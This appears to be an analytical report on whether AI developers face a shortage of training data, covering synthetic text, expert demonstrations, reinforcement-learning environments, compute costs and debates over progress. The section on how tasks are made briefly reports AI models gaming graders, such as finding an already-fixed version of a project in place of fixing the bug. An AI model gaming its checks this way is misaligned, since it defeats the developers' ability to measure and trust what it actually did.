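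Dohmatob and colleagues later showed that collapse can persist when developers mix real and synthetic data. According to Kang and colleagues' summary of that work, even 1% synthetic text caused collapse in a model with 124 million parameters trained on simple stories. Dohmatob and colleagues thought that larger models might reduce the problem without eliminating it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites an argument that adding data only delays collapse. In contrast, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference.

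Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several of them, ranging from a rapid breakdown in performance to any increase in error. A small share of real data can prevent a breakdown even though a small share of synthetic data still does some harm. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as error much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. But a developer who has run out of human text can't get that much natural data, so the useful comparison for them is with the human text alone, repeated as often as it helps.

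By that standard, synthetic text can help in pretraining even though it never helps in the averaging example. In that example, the first model already extracts all the information in the real data, whereas language models leave a lot unlearned. The type of synthetic text also matters. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but their results with textbook chapters partly matched the predictions of model collapse. That makes sense because each rephrased text is based on a human document, while the chapters were generated from keywords.

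All of this pretraining evidence covers a single round, in which one model writes text and another trains on it, so it can't rule out gradual losses over many generations. Keeping human text separate is also getting harder because so many web pages now contain machine-written text. Roberts and colleagues avoided this problem by using only pages archived before 2023, but a developer who needs new text can't do that.

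### How many times human text can be stretched

The best evidence is that rewriting a fixed stock of human text reduces loss as much as having about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much text, on top of the gain from careful repetition. That would raise Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 300 trillion tokens, which already allows for repetition, to between 440 trillion and 540 trillion, and postpone a shortage by four to nine months at the growth rates used earlier.

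The combined gain from repeating and rewriting text is larger for a developer that has trained its models on the text only once. Training on it four times is equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much text, according to Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. If the gains multiply, adding rewrites brings the total to between 5.5 and 6.7 times the original text, still short of the tenfold increase in data that one compute-optimal generation needs.

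Yu and Xiong's method might do better, since their factor of 3.4 for the largest model would postpone a shortage by 11 to 18 months. But that factor depends on test accuracy and was higher for smaller models. The lower range is also uncertain, because it comes from 200 million tokens of text and a rewriter much stronger than the model trained on its output. If *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* is right about large models, a frontier developer would gain almost nothing from rewriting general text and would do better to repeat the original.

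## Data that takes time to produce

Training on repeated or rewritten web text can't teach a model much about work that nobody has written down. Developers have to produce new data about that work or pay someone else to. The four main kinds are demonstrations by experts, reinforcement-learning environments, the model's own scored attempts at tasks, and records of real work or physical experiments. The supply of all four depends on how quickly people and machines can produce more.

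### How one item is made

An expert makes a demonstration by doing a task and recording the steps, which the model learns to predict as it would any other text. One good demonstration of a task is enough to train on, and it doesn't need an automatic score. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter, and one founder told them that companies behind the leaders tend to prefer demonstrations because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. Production depends on how many hours experts work and how quickly someone can check the results, including whether contractors did the work themselves instead of asking a language model.

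An environment is a setting in which the model can act, such as a copy of a website or a software project. A task adds an instruction and a grader, which scores the result. For example, the environment could be a software project with a bug. The instruction would be to fix the bug, and the grader would run the project's tests. One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

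The grader is often the hardest part to get right. Models find ways to score well without doing the task, for instance by looking up a later version of the project in which someone has fixed the bug. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to rule out such tricks. The task must also be difficult but possible. If the model never succeeds, another expert has to solve the task without seeing the answer, to show that it can be done.

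Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. Prices for environments vary even more. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies at about $20,000 each and can reuse them for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees cited a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack.

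Once a task exists, generating and scoring attempts at it takes no further human work, so the main limits are computing power and elapsed time. More chips let a developer run more attempts at once, but they do little to shorten a single long attempt, because each step depends on the one before.

Records of real work take longer. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, former GovAI researcher Tom Reed gives an extreme example in which every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera, narrates their work and answers the AI's questions. Reed suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, that the first round wouldn't work, and that they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Physical experiments can take even longer. Finding out which medicines slow ageing might take 60 years.

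### How reinforcement learning turns compute into data

Reinforcement learning can produce many attempts from a small number of tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained models on 48,000 maths problems. At each of 200 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems. That makes about 1.6 million answers, or about 34 per problem.

The training algorithm compares each answer with the others to the same problem. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those differences. If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

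How often this happens depends on the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The table assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently.

| Pass rate | Chance that 16 attempts include both a success and a failure | Chance with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 98% | 28% | 73% |

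This is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Tasks also become less useful as the model improves. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) dropped problems once the model solved them 90% of the time, and got a better final result than when they kept them. A developer therefore needs a continuing supply of harder tasks, and can only tell which ones are at the right difficulty by testing them on the current model.

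### How little a long attempt reveals

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord compares how much information a model can get from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. He measures it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In pretraining, each token provides at most 16 bits early on and about 3 bits for most of the run, because by then the model can predict much of what comes next.

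A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is, and even less if the result is predictable. At a pass rate of 2%, it averages only 0.14 bits. Ord estimates that OpenAI's first reasoning models, from the o1 era, used over 10,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt, and guesses that the longest software tasks take about a million. The score therefore provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens in the first case and less than one bit per million in the second.

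If a developer runs 64 attempts at one task, each 500,000 tokens long, the model writes 32 million tokens and receives at most 64 bits of information from the scores. Pretraining on the same number of tokens would provide up to 96 million bits, 1.5 million times as much. Ord quotes Steve Newman, who says that progress would be slow on projects that last a month, because the model would learn only one bit per month.

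Ord notes that these are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less than the limit from either kind of training. The bits also differ in value. Much of the information in web text concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, while a score shows whether the model did what the developer wanted. Graders can also provide more information by giving partial credit. The comparison shows that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to acquire broad knowledge, but it is much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is inefficient for improving a particular skill. Ord guesses that models will keep getting better at the tasks developers choose and will gain less in other areas.

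### What happens with more reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study how pass rates rise with reinforcement-learning compute. Pass rates followed an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C½/C)^s)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C½ is the amount that achieves half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. With an s of 2, roughly the value for the paper's best recipe, a model achieves 50% of the possible gain at C½, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the paper's longest run accurately predicted the result at 100,000 hours.

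The ceiling applies only to a given model and set of training data, and other choices can raise it. Calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61% in one set-up, and longer reasoning and larger batches also helped. Using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, a larger, sparse model overtook the final result of an 8-billion-parameter model. Better pretraining can therefore greatly reduce the number of attempts needed later.

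In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord is more pessimistic. On OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the score on a maths exam from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. Letting the trained model think for longer achieves the same improvement with 100 times the compute per answer.

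Early gains from reinforcement learning required little extra compute because developers started from a low level. Khatri and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds 9% of the pretraining compute to the total. Once the two are equal, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord thought in November 2025 that developers were close to this point, and that a gain as big as the one between successive GPT models would require about a million times more reinforcement-learning compute.

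The figure of a million is very uncertain. Ord got it by combining slopes from a few charts with other researchers' estimates of how thinking time compares with pretraining. He also extrapolated compute while holding everything else roughly constant, but Khatri and colleagues found that the recipe and the starting model make a big difference. Even if the figure is wrong, reinforcement learning can't keep growing much faster than total compute once it makes up most of the total.

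It is also hard to tell from short runs where performance will level off. Cheng and colleagues show that an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute can both approximate the same stretch of training. How well either predicts later results depends on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

Cheng and colleagues also examined what the model learns from the extra attempts. They compared 3,840 answers to 240 questions before and after training on maths. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, so the model had mostly narrowed its choices. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question, although the original model might have used it if it had written more answers.

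With 1,024 tries at each problem, the trained models often solved fewer maths problems than the original ones. But on BoxNet, a task that one of the original models rarely solved, training raised that model's success rate with 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. So training on scored attempts largely makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, and sometimes helps it solve problems it could rarely solve before. It depends on pretraining for those occasional successes.

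### More attempts or more tasks

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of "more data": more attempts at existing tasks, more tasks in existing environments, and more environments with new rules. More compute produces more attempts, but people usually have to provide at least some of the tasks and environments.

Developers can reuse tasks many times. Khatri and colleagues increased compute by training repeatedly on the same 52,000 or so maths problems. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that when problems are scarce, moderate reuse is highly effective, and the total number of training examples matters more than how many are unique. This makes sense because the model writes new attempts each time, whereas a repeated web page always has the same words. But reuse stops helping once the model can solve the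 tasks almost every time.

Variety in the training problems also helps. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,000 real programming problems with training it on 20,000 synthetic ones spread over four kinds of environment. The model trained on synthetic problems did better on maths tests outside its training, and it also solved more programming problems when given ten tries at each. Machine-written tasks can therefore replace some human-written ones, at least where a program can check the answers.

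*EnvFactory* (2026) trained models to use software tools in 50, 75 and 85 environments. The gain from 50 to 75 was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which the paper describes as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would have been smaller even if every environment had helped equally. The full collection of 2,575 tasks shows how much a small set can teach, but it is too small to show how returns change over several generations of models.

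### How much developers spend

Will Depue's July 2026 essay *A Stargate for Data* estimates that AI developers pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data. He expects this spending to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, but he also describes the increase as more than tenfold, which would put it only somewhere above $70 billion. He gives no source for the $7 billion, and the essay argues that data companies are good investments.

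Other spending figures differ widely, partly because they cover different things. Sean Cai puts spending at $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each large developer, but AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026) points out that he doesn't establish what this includes. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, roughly 10 to 100 times as many as Khatri and colleagues used.

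Data from suppliers still costs far less than compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Depue's figure of $7 billion for the whole industry's spending on data is less than a tenth of these two companies' combined annual compute spending, if Anthropic's quarterly rate holds for a year.

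*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* reaches the opposite conclusion because it counts only the compute for final training runs, not the cost of building data centres or of the research beforehand. Both comparisons can be right, since final runs are a small part of the total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

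Spending on suppliers also leaves out data that developers generate with their own chips. Transformer mentions guesses that this takes around 20% of compute. Denain and Wu's analysis doesn't confirm that number. It lists synthetic data, experiments and unreleased models among the uses of the rest of the research and development budget, but gives no separate share for any of them.

Compute also affects how much it makes sense to pay for a task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 for one training run. Using the task in five runs would cost $2,400, more than most tasks cost to make. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if developers buy expensive ones. The 500,000-token figure is a projection for one year ahead, based on attempts getting five times longer each year. With attempts of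 100,000 tokens, five runs would cost $480. The argument still holds, because a broken task wastes all the compute a developer spends on it.

### Whether experts are scarce

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments that teach AI models to resist hidden malicious instructions. He told the publication Transformer that a lack of human expertise severely limits production. The company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire." He warned that expanding too quickly would "just produce slop." He also doubts that recordings of experts at work are structured enough for current training methods.

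One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. Depue writes that Mercor, a large data supplier, is rumoured to have a few million experts under contract. Sources probably disagree about how hard experts are to find because they have different kinds of work in mind. Many people can judge whether a spreadsheet is correct, but few can invent new attacks on the best AI models.

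All of these people stand to gain if buyers believe that experts are scarce and quality control is difficult, because scarcity justifies high prices and difficulty is a reason to hire a specialist company. But Barber and Denain heard similar complaints from researchers at companies that buy or build environments, so the quality problem is probably real. Finding and training good experts and checkers takes time, even when there is money to pay for more of them.

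### How production rates determine the wait

A simple model, original to this report and not a published forecast, shows how long developers might have to wait for enough of this data. It assumes that old items remain useful and that each generation needs ten times as many items as the last, just as compute-optimal pretraining needs ten times as many tokens.

If a developer produces data at a constant rate, each tenfold increase takes ten times longer than the one before. A developer that has a million tasks and makes a million more each year needs 9 years to reach 10 million and another 90 to reach 100 million.

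If production grows by a factor of g every year, the total eventually grows at the same rate, and the wait is the same each time:

wait = ln 10 / ln g

Production that triples every year gives a wait of about 2.1 years. If it doubles, the wait is 3.3 years.

Compute that grows fivefold a year takes 2.9 years to grow a hundredfold. For data to grow tenfold over the same period, data production must grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year. Developers will have to wait for data if production grows more slowly than that, and for compute if it grows faster.

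Depue's forecast of $100 billion by 2030 implies that spending grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year. If prices stayed the same, output would grow at the same rate and take about 3.5 years to increase tenfold. This is slower than the growth in compute, but the estimate excludes data that developers produce themselves.

Items may also take longer to make as models improve. Once a model can do an hour's work, it has to be trained on tasks that last a day, and an expert may need a day to demonstrate or check one. Suppose the number of items produced has been tripling every year, and total effort, in expert hours, continues to triple. The table shows what happens if the effort per item starts to grow.

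| Growth in effort per item, per year | Growth in items produced, per year | First tenfold increase | Second tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.5× | 2× | 2.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 2× | 1.5× | 3.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 3× | None | 8.2 years | 82 years |
| 4× | Falls by a quarter | Never | Never |

In the last row, the total levels off at less than five times its starting size. The supply of long tasks can therefore grow too slowly even when spending grows rapidly. The effect is weaker if a task takes much less time to write than to do, or if models do some of the writing and checking.

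The same problem can affect scored attempts. If compute grows fivefold a year and attempts become five times longer each year, as Mechanize assumes, a developer that always gives the same share of compute to reinforcement learning can run no more attempts this year than last. If each generation needs ten times as many attempts as the one before, running them would then take ten times as long. Developers can delay this by giving reinforcement learning a larger share of compute, but only until that share reaches 100%.

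Retiring old tasks adds little to the wait. To go from 1 million tasks to 10 million, a developer that replaced every task between generations would need 10 million new ones instead of 9 million, which would take only 11% longer at constant production.

Elapsed time is a separate constraint from effort because hiring more people doesn't shorten it. A thousand month-long projects can run at once, but none will finish in less than a month. This matters most when work has to happen in sequence, for example because developers need to see how the current model performs before they design the next tasks. Ten rounds of month-long projects then take at least ten months. If the next model can't start training without the results of a two-year experiment, the developer has to wait two years for them, however much it spends.

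### Whether this data needs to grow tenfold

The tenfold increase comes from experiments on predicting text, and nobody has shown that it applies to expert tasks. Khatri and colleagues leave it to future work to find scaling laws that connect reinforcement learning to pretraining compute, model size and the amount of training data.

The nearest equivalent comes from video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch in two simulated games and found that the best model size grows with compute (C) as C^0.44 in one and C^0.43 in the other. Compute is model size times the number of game frames, so the frames must grow as C^0.56 or C^0.57, or 13- to 14-fold per generation. That is close to the result for text, but the frames are more like attempts than tasks, and the game produces them automatically. Zheng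 and colleagues also argue that not every environment will have a scaling law. In one of the games, the best model size sometimes fell as compute increased, although the overall trend was upwards.

If reuse lets each generation manage with three times as many tasks as the last instead of ten, the wait between generations would be one year when production triples every year. With constant production, each wait would be three times as long as the one before, instead of ten times. The wait depends heavily on this multiple, which is the least certain number in the model.

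Demand might also depend more on how many skills a developer wants to cover than on how much compute it has. Training on one subject doesn't reliably help with others. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same maths problems, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tests in other subjects. Depue thinks that developers will need data on every application, workflow and unusual case. Suppose this means 10,000 tasks for each of 1,000 occupations, at $2,000 per task. The total would be $20 billion, or about three years of spending at the rate he currently estimates. The numbers of tasks and occupations are invented, but a need of this kind would be finite, and a developer could meet it even if production never grew.

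## Whether a data shortage slows AI progress

Developers can stretch old text and pay for new data, but both have limits. Some writers conclude that AI progress will slow down. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI models have improved largely because developers kept multiplying the training data.
2. The supply of human data won't keep multiplying.
3. The substitutes are weaker than human data or slower to produce.
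4. Progress will therefore slow down.

The conclusion follows only if developers can't learn to get the same results from less data. Much of the dispute is about that unstated assumption, although people also dispute the first three steps.

### Whether progress came from more data

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that models have improved mainly because developers added more and better data. He doubts that models learn much more from a given amount of data than they did a few years ago. He counts reinforcement learning as a way of making data, and argues that it works only if the model already succeeds occasionally, so the model first needs demonstrations from experts. These demonstrations are very specific. For example, data suppliers advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files. Patel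 thinks each such skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed in an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks AI would be about as good today without the last two doublings of expert data. In his view, reinforcement-learning environments have improved mostly because researchers now know which ones to build and because AI models do much of the building. He guesses that developers spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replied that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it.

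Both could be right, because Patel's analogy is about losing all expert data and Greenblatt's claim is about the last few increases in data. In a shortage, data still grows, but more slowly, so Greenblatt's claim is more relevant to the argument for a slowdown, though he gave no measurement to support it.

Patel also points to how quickly competitors catch up, citing an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He thinks they catch up quickly because data is easy to copy. A competitor can train on a public model's answers but can't see its architecture or training settings. However, developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish detailed reports on their methods, so techniques can spread quickly too.

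### Data that nobody has recorded

Projections of when human text will run out concern text people have already written. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most tasks the useful data doesn't exist. The web has plenty of descriptions of work and advice about it, but rarely a record of the steps involved. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code on the web is the work itself.

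Reed thinks models get good only at what they can practise. He cites Mechanize's account of how it makes environments, in which one engineer spends a week fixing one failure seen in a leading model. If reinforcement learning generalised well, he argues, this piecemeal work would be unnecessary. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help with skills a model can't practise, because even a model that learns a thousand times more from each example learns nothing when it has no examples.

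Reed gives two reasons why simulations can't fill the gap. One is that an AI can't tell whether it is improving at a task with only an imperfect test. On SWE-bench, a programming test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The other is that some information exists only once people react to a product or a decision, so no simulation can contain it beforehand. Reed builds on Herbie Bradley's work, which warns against treating an AI developer as "a black box separate from the world."

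The point about zero examples is weaker than it seems, because a new employee also starts with no experience of a particular job and learns by doing it. Greenblatt expects AI models to do the same after training in many environments that reward quick adaptation. He says that in an hour, a current model can learn about as much about a large body of code as a person does in a few weeks, though not as much as someone who has worked on it for two years. This is evidence that models learn quickly at first, but not that they reach mastery. Reed's main point also still stands, because a model can learn on the job only if it is given the job to do.

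There is a similar dispute about whether skills transfer. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* argues that a model can learn a skill without training on many checkable examples of it. Greenblatt says it is hard to find any kind of work, even hard-to-grade work, where Anthropic's Mythos is not much better than GPT-4. But developers have also been buying data on many kinds of work, and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from transfer.

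The remaining disagreement is largely about time. Reed told Transformer that small delays in collecting and learning to use new data would add up and could lengthen the transition to superhuman AI by several years. Tom Davidson is more optimistic in his September 2026 essay for Forethought. He calculates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would gather about 300 years of experience per occupation in four months. Jobs that only one person does would take longer.

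Davidson's bigger worry is that companies will refuse to share their data because it gives them an advantage over competitors. He expects most of them to agree eventually, either for a very high price or under a deal in which the resulting AI works only for them. But companies can fail to agree even when all of them would gain. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Davidson gives the example of three sandwich companies that each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, the industry would earn $5, and the third company would take $4 of it because the AI company still needed its data. The two sellers would be left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they earned before. However the companies split the $9, at least one would get $3 or less and could earn more by refusing to sell and taking $4. Davidson isn't sure how realistic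 this is.

### How much data a person needs

Patel's main evidence that AI depends on data is that people need far less of it than models do. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion, which is 180,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion would be a million times that figure.

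Patel makes a similar comparison for driving, which a teenager learns in about 20 hours. He says Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even if all 16 years of the teenager's earlier experience count as training. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours, so this implies roughly 90 million to 900 million hours of driving. Patel gives no source for the multiple.

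He also responds to three objections:

- **Evolution did the pretraining.** The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, and only 1% to 2% of it codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. Patel concludes that evolution can't have stored the equivalent of a trained model, and more likely found a good way of learning. But the genome's small size doesn't show how long researchers would need to find something as good.
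- **People also learn from their senses.** Patel accepts that sensory experience would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the gap with Qwen3 shrinks to 360. He replies that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent as everyone else. However, they still have their other senses, so this shows only that neither sight nor hearing is essential. Sensory experience as a whole may still contribute a great deal.
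- **The brain is bigger.** It has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. Patel replies that greater size can't close the gap, and the standard formula supports him, since even an infinitely large model would need only about seven times less data.

The comparison doesn't account for how many more subjects a model learns about than a person does. No adult has studied law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages. A fairer test would compare the data each needs to learn one skill, as the driving example does. Patel also points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. A student may try a textbook problem once or twice, whereas reinforcement learning can involve hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task.

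It also leaves out what models learn after training. A model can pick up a new task from instructions and examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. Davidson says this is already much more sample-efficient than training, though it doesn't yet work over periods as long as people learn over. People can also choose what to study next and get feedback on their own mistakes. In the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, one commenter notes that pretraining offers neither and expects reinforcement learning to close part of the gap. Another still thinks the brain is far more efficient.

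A large gap in sample efficiency does not necessarily slow progress. Patel himself says that developers can tolerate inefficient training because they train a model once and use it in billions of sessions. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay compares the preoccupation with sample efficiency to planning a career around one's weaknesses instead of strengths. The gap is also a reason for hope among people who expect rapid progress, since the brain shows that a much better way of learning is possible.

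### Why Davidson expects acceleration to continue

Davidson divides the future into three phases. In the first, developers keep scaling up until AI matches people at AI research. In the second, which he calls a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own software quickly while the amount of hardware stays roughly constant. In the third, AI learns the rest of the economy's jobs. He accepts that data shortages might significantly delay the first phase, but his argument is mainly about the second. Greenblatt's median estimate is that automated research would produce four or five years' worth of AI progress in one year.

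Davidson doesn't think the quantity of data will be the limit in that phase. He defines software progress as reaching the same capability with less compute and less data. Researchers need more experiments to make that progress, but they can use the same data in each one. And if compute stays constant, developers couldn't process ever more tokens anyway.

This shows that the number of tokens needn't grow, but it doesn't explain how developers would manage with fewer. Making each token more useful would require a source of better data. Davidson acknowledges this need and describes two ways it would slow AI progress.

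The first limit is on quality. Today developers filter out poor text, pay experts for demonstrations and build environments from software that people wrote. OpenAI has reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers to build financial models as training data. Once AI is better than the best experts, there is no human work of higher quality to collect. AI would have to produce better examples itself, by thinking for longer or by solving problems whose answers it can check. Davidson thinks this is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but producing examples this way takes more work and compute.

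The second is what he calls a "paradigm tax". Current models understand the transformer design because people have written millions of tutorials, posts and programs that explain or use it. If an AI invents something equally important, nobody will have written about it yet. The AI might then understand its own inventions less well than human researchers would. It could write the missing material itself or become a more efficient learner, but either would take time.

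Davidson would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the software intelligence explosion. He also thinks progress would keep accelerating, because each problem makes every step harder by about the same amount.

### Whether the delay is the same at every step

Suppose that without a data problem, three equal steps of progress would take 12, 6 and 3 months. If data problems make every step take 1.5 times as long, the steps take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Each is still half as long as the one before. But if the delay itself grows, progress can stop accelerating:

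| Effect of data problems | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Delay factor of 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Delay factor of 1, 2, 4, 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Every step takes 3 months longer | 15 | 9 | 6 | 4.5 |

In this example, progress accelerates as long as the delay factor less than doubles from one step to the next. Davidson's argument holds even if the delay factor grows, provided it grows more slowly than the steps would otherwise shrink.

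He expects an equal delay because, once AI has passed the best human data, no later step can draw on it. That is true, but replacing the human data may not take the same effort each time. An AI's first new technique might resemble things people have written about, while its fifth might not. Checking the AI's work could also get harder as the work gets more advanced. On the other hand, a better AI should be better at writing its own training material, and the paradigm tax disappears once AI can learn a new idea from a short description. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

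Davidson also considers the possibility that data has already been getting gradually harder to improve as it approaches the level of the best experts. Past progress would then already include that slowdown, and progress could be faster than the trend once AI passes that level. He thinks a single slowdown at that level is more likely.

A fixed delay, as in the last row of the table, is a greater problem for learning from the real world. If every step needs three months of new recordings or physical experiments, no step can take less than three months. This affects AI research less because most of its experiments run on computers, so Davidson's assumption is more plausible for AI research than for the jobs Reed has in mind.

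Acceleration could also fail because of what Davidson classes as a shortage of compute. Some software improvements work better in larger training runs, so software progress might be only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. He says this could very plausibly prevent an explosion.

### Better algorithms or better data

Davidson's forecast extends the past rate of software progress into the future, so it matters where that progress came from. In an analysis for Epoch AI, Anson Ho estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Greenblatt thinks developers could now use GPT-3's training compute to train a model moderately better than GPT-4, which used about 70 times as much compute, according to unconfirmed figures from Epoch.

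Ho finds his estimate of a tenfold gain each year hard to explain by algorithms alone. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so the estimate implies a gain of about a million times between them, yet their designs are fairly similar. He considers two explanations, that data improved and that some algorithms help more at larger scale.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data. He notes that Qwen3 is far more capable than Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training method, and credits Qwen3's larger and better-targeted training data. He admits that he doesn't present detailed evidence. The models also differ more than he suggests, since the largest Qwen3 model is sparse and took about six times as much compute to train as the largest Llama 2.

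Training on another model's output can also produce large apparent gains. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. But the 3% figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, so it overstates how much compute a developer without such a model could save.

The evidence for the effect of scale comes from experiments that compare the transformer with an older type of network, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continued to 10²³ operations, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. So developers may have gained a lot by using an existing design, the transformer, in bigger runs. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the extrapolation goes 100,000 times beyond the largest scale tested.

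Fogelson, a co-author of the experiments, rejects the idea that data accounts for whatever these algorithms don't explain. The study doesn't make that claim, and it measured efficiency by loss, which has no simple relationship with performance on useful tasks.

Patel and Han tested the question more directly, in the experiment where they found that newer datasets cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Millidge had proposed a very similar test. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's in 2019 to that of OLMo 2, an open model, in 2025. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select pages from a much larger crawl.

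These compute savings imply that models also need less data. In compute-optimal training, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so a 3.7-fold saving in compute corresponds to about 1.9 times fewer tokens. On this evidence, six years of better recipes roughly halved the text a model needs, which is tiny compared with the 180,000-fold gap between Qwen3 and a person.

The exact numbers are uncertain. Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, in which case they should multiply to a combined gain of about 44 times. But when both changed together, efficiency improved by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times in total. Either the gains overlap or the measurements are noisy. Patel and Han also think many new recipes are valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible, which small experiments can't show. The experiment didn't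 cover synthetic data, expert data or reinforcement learning.

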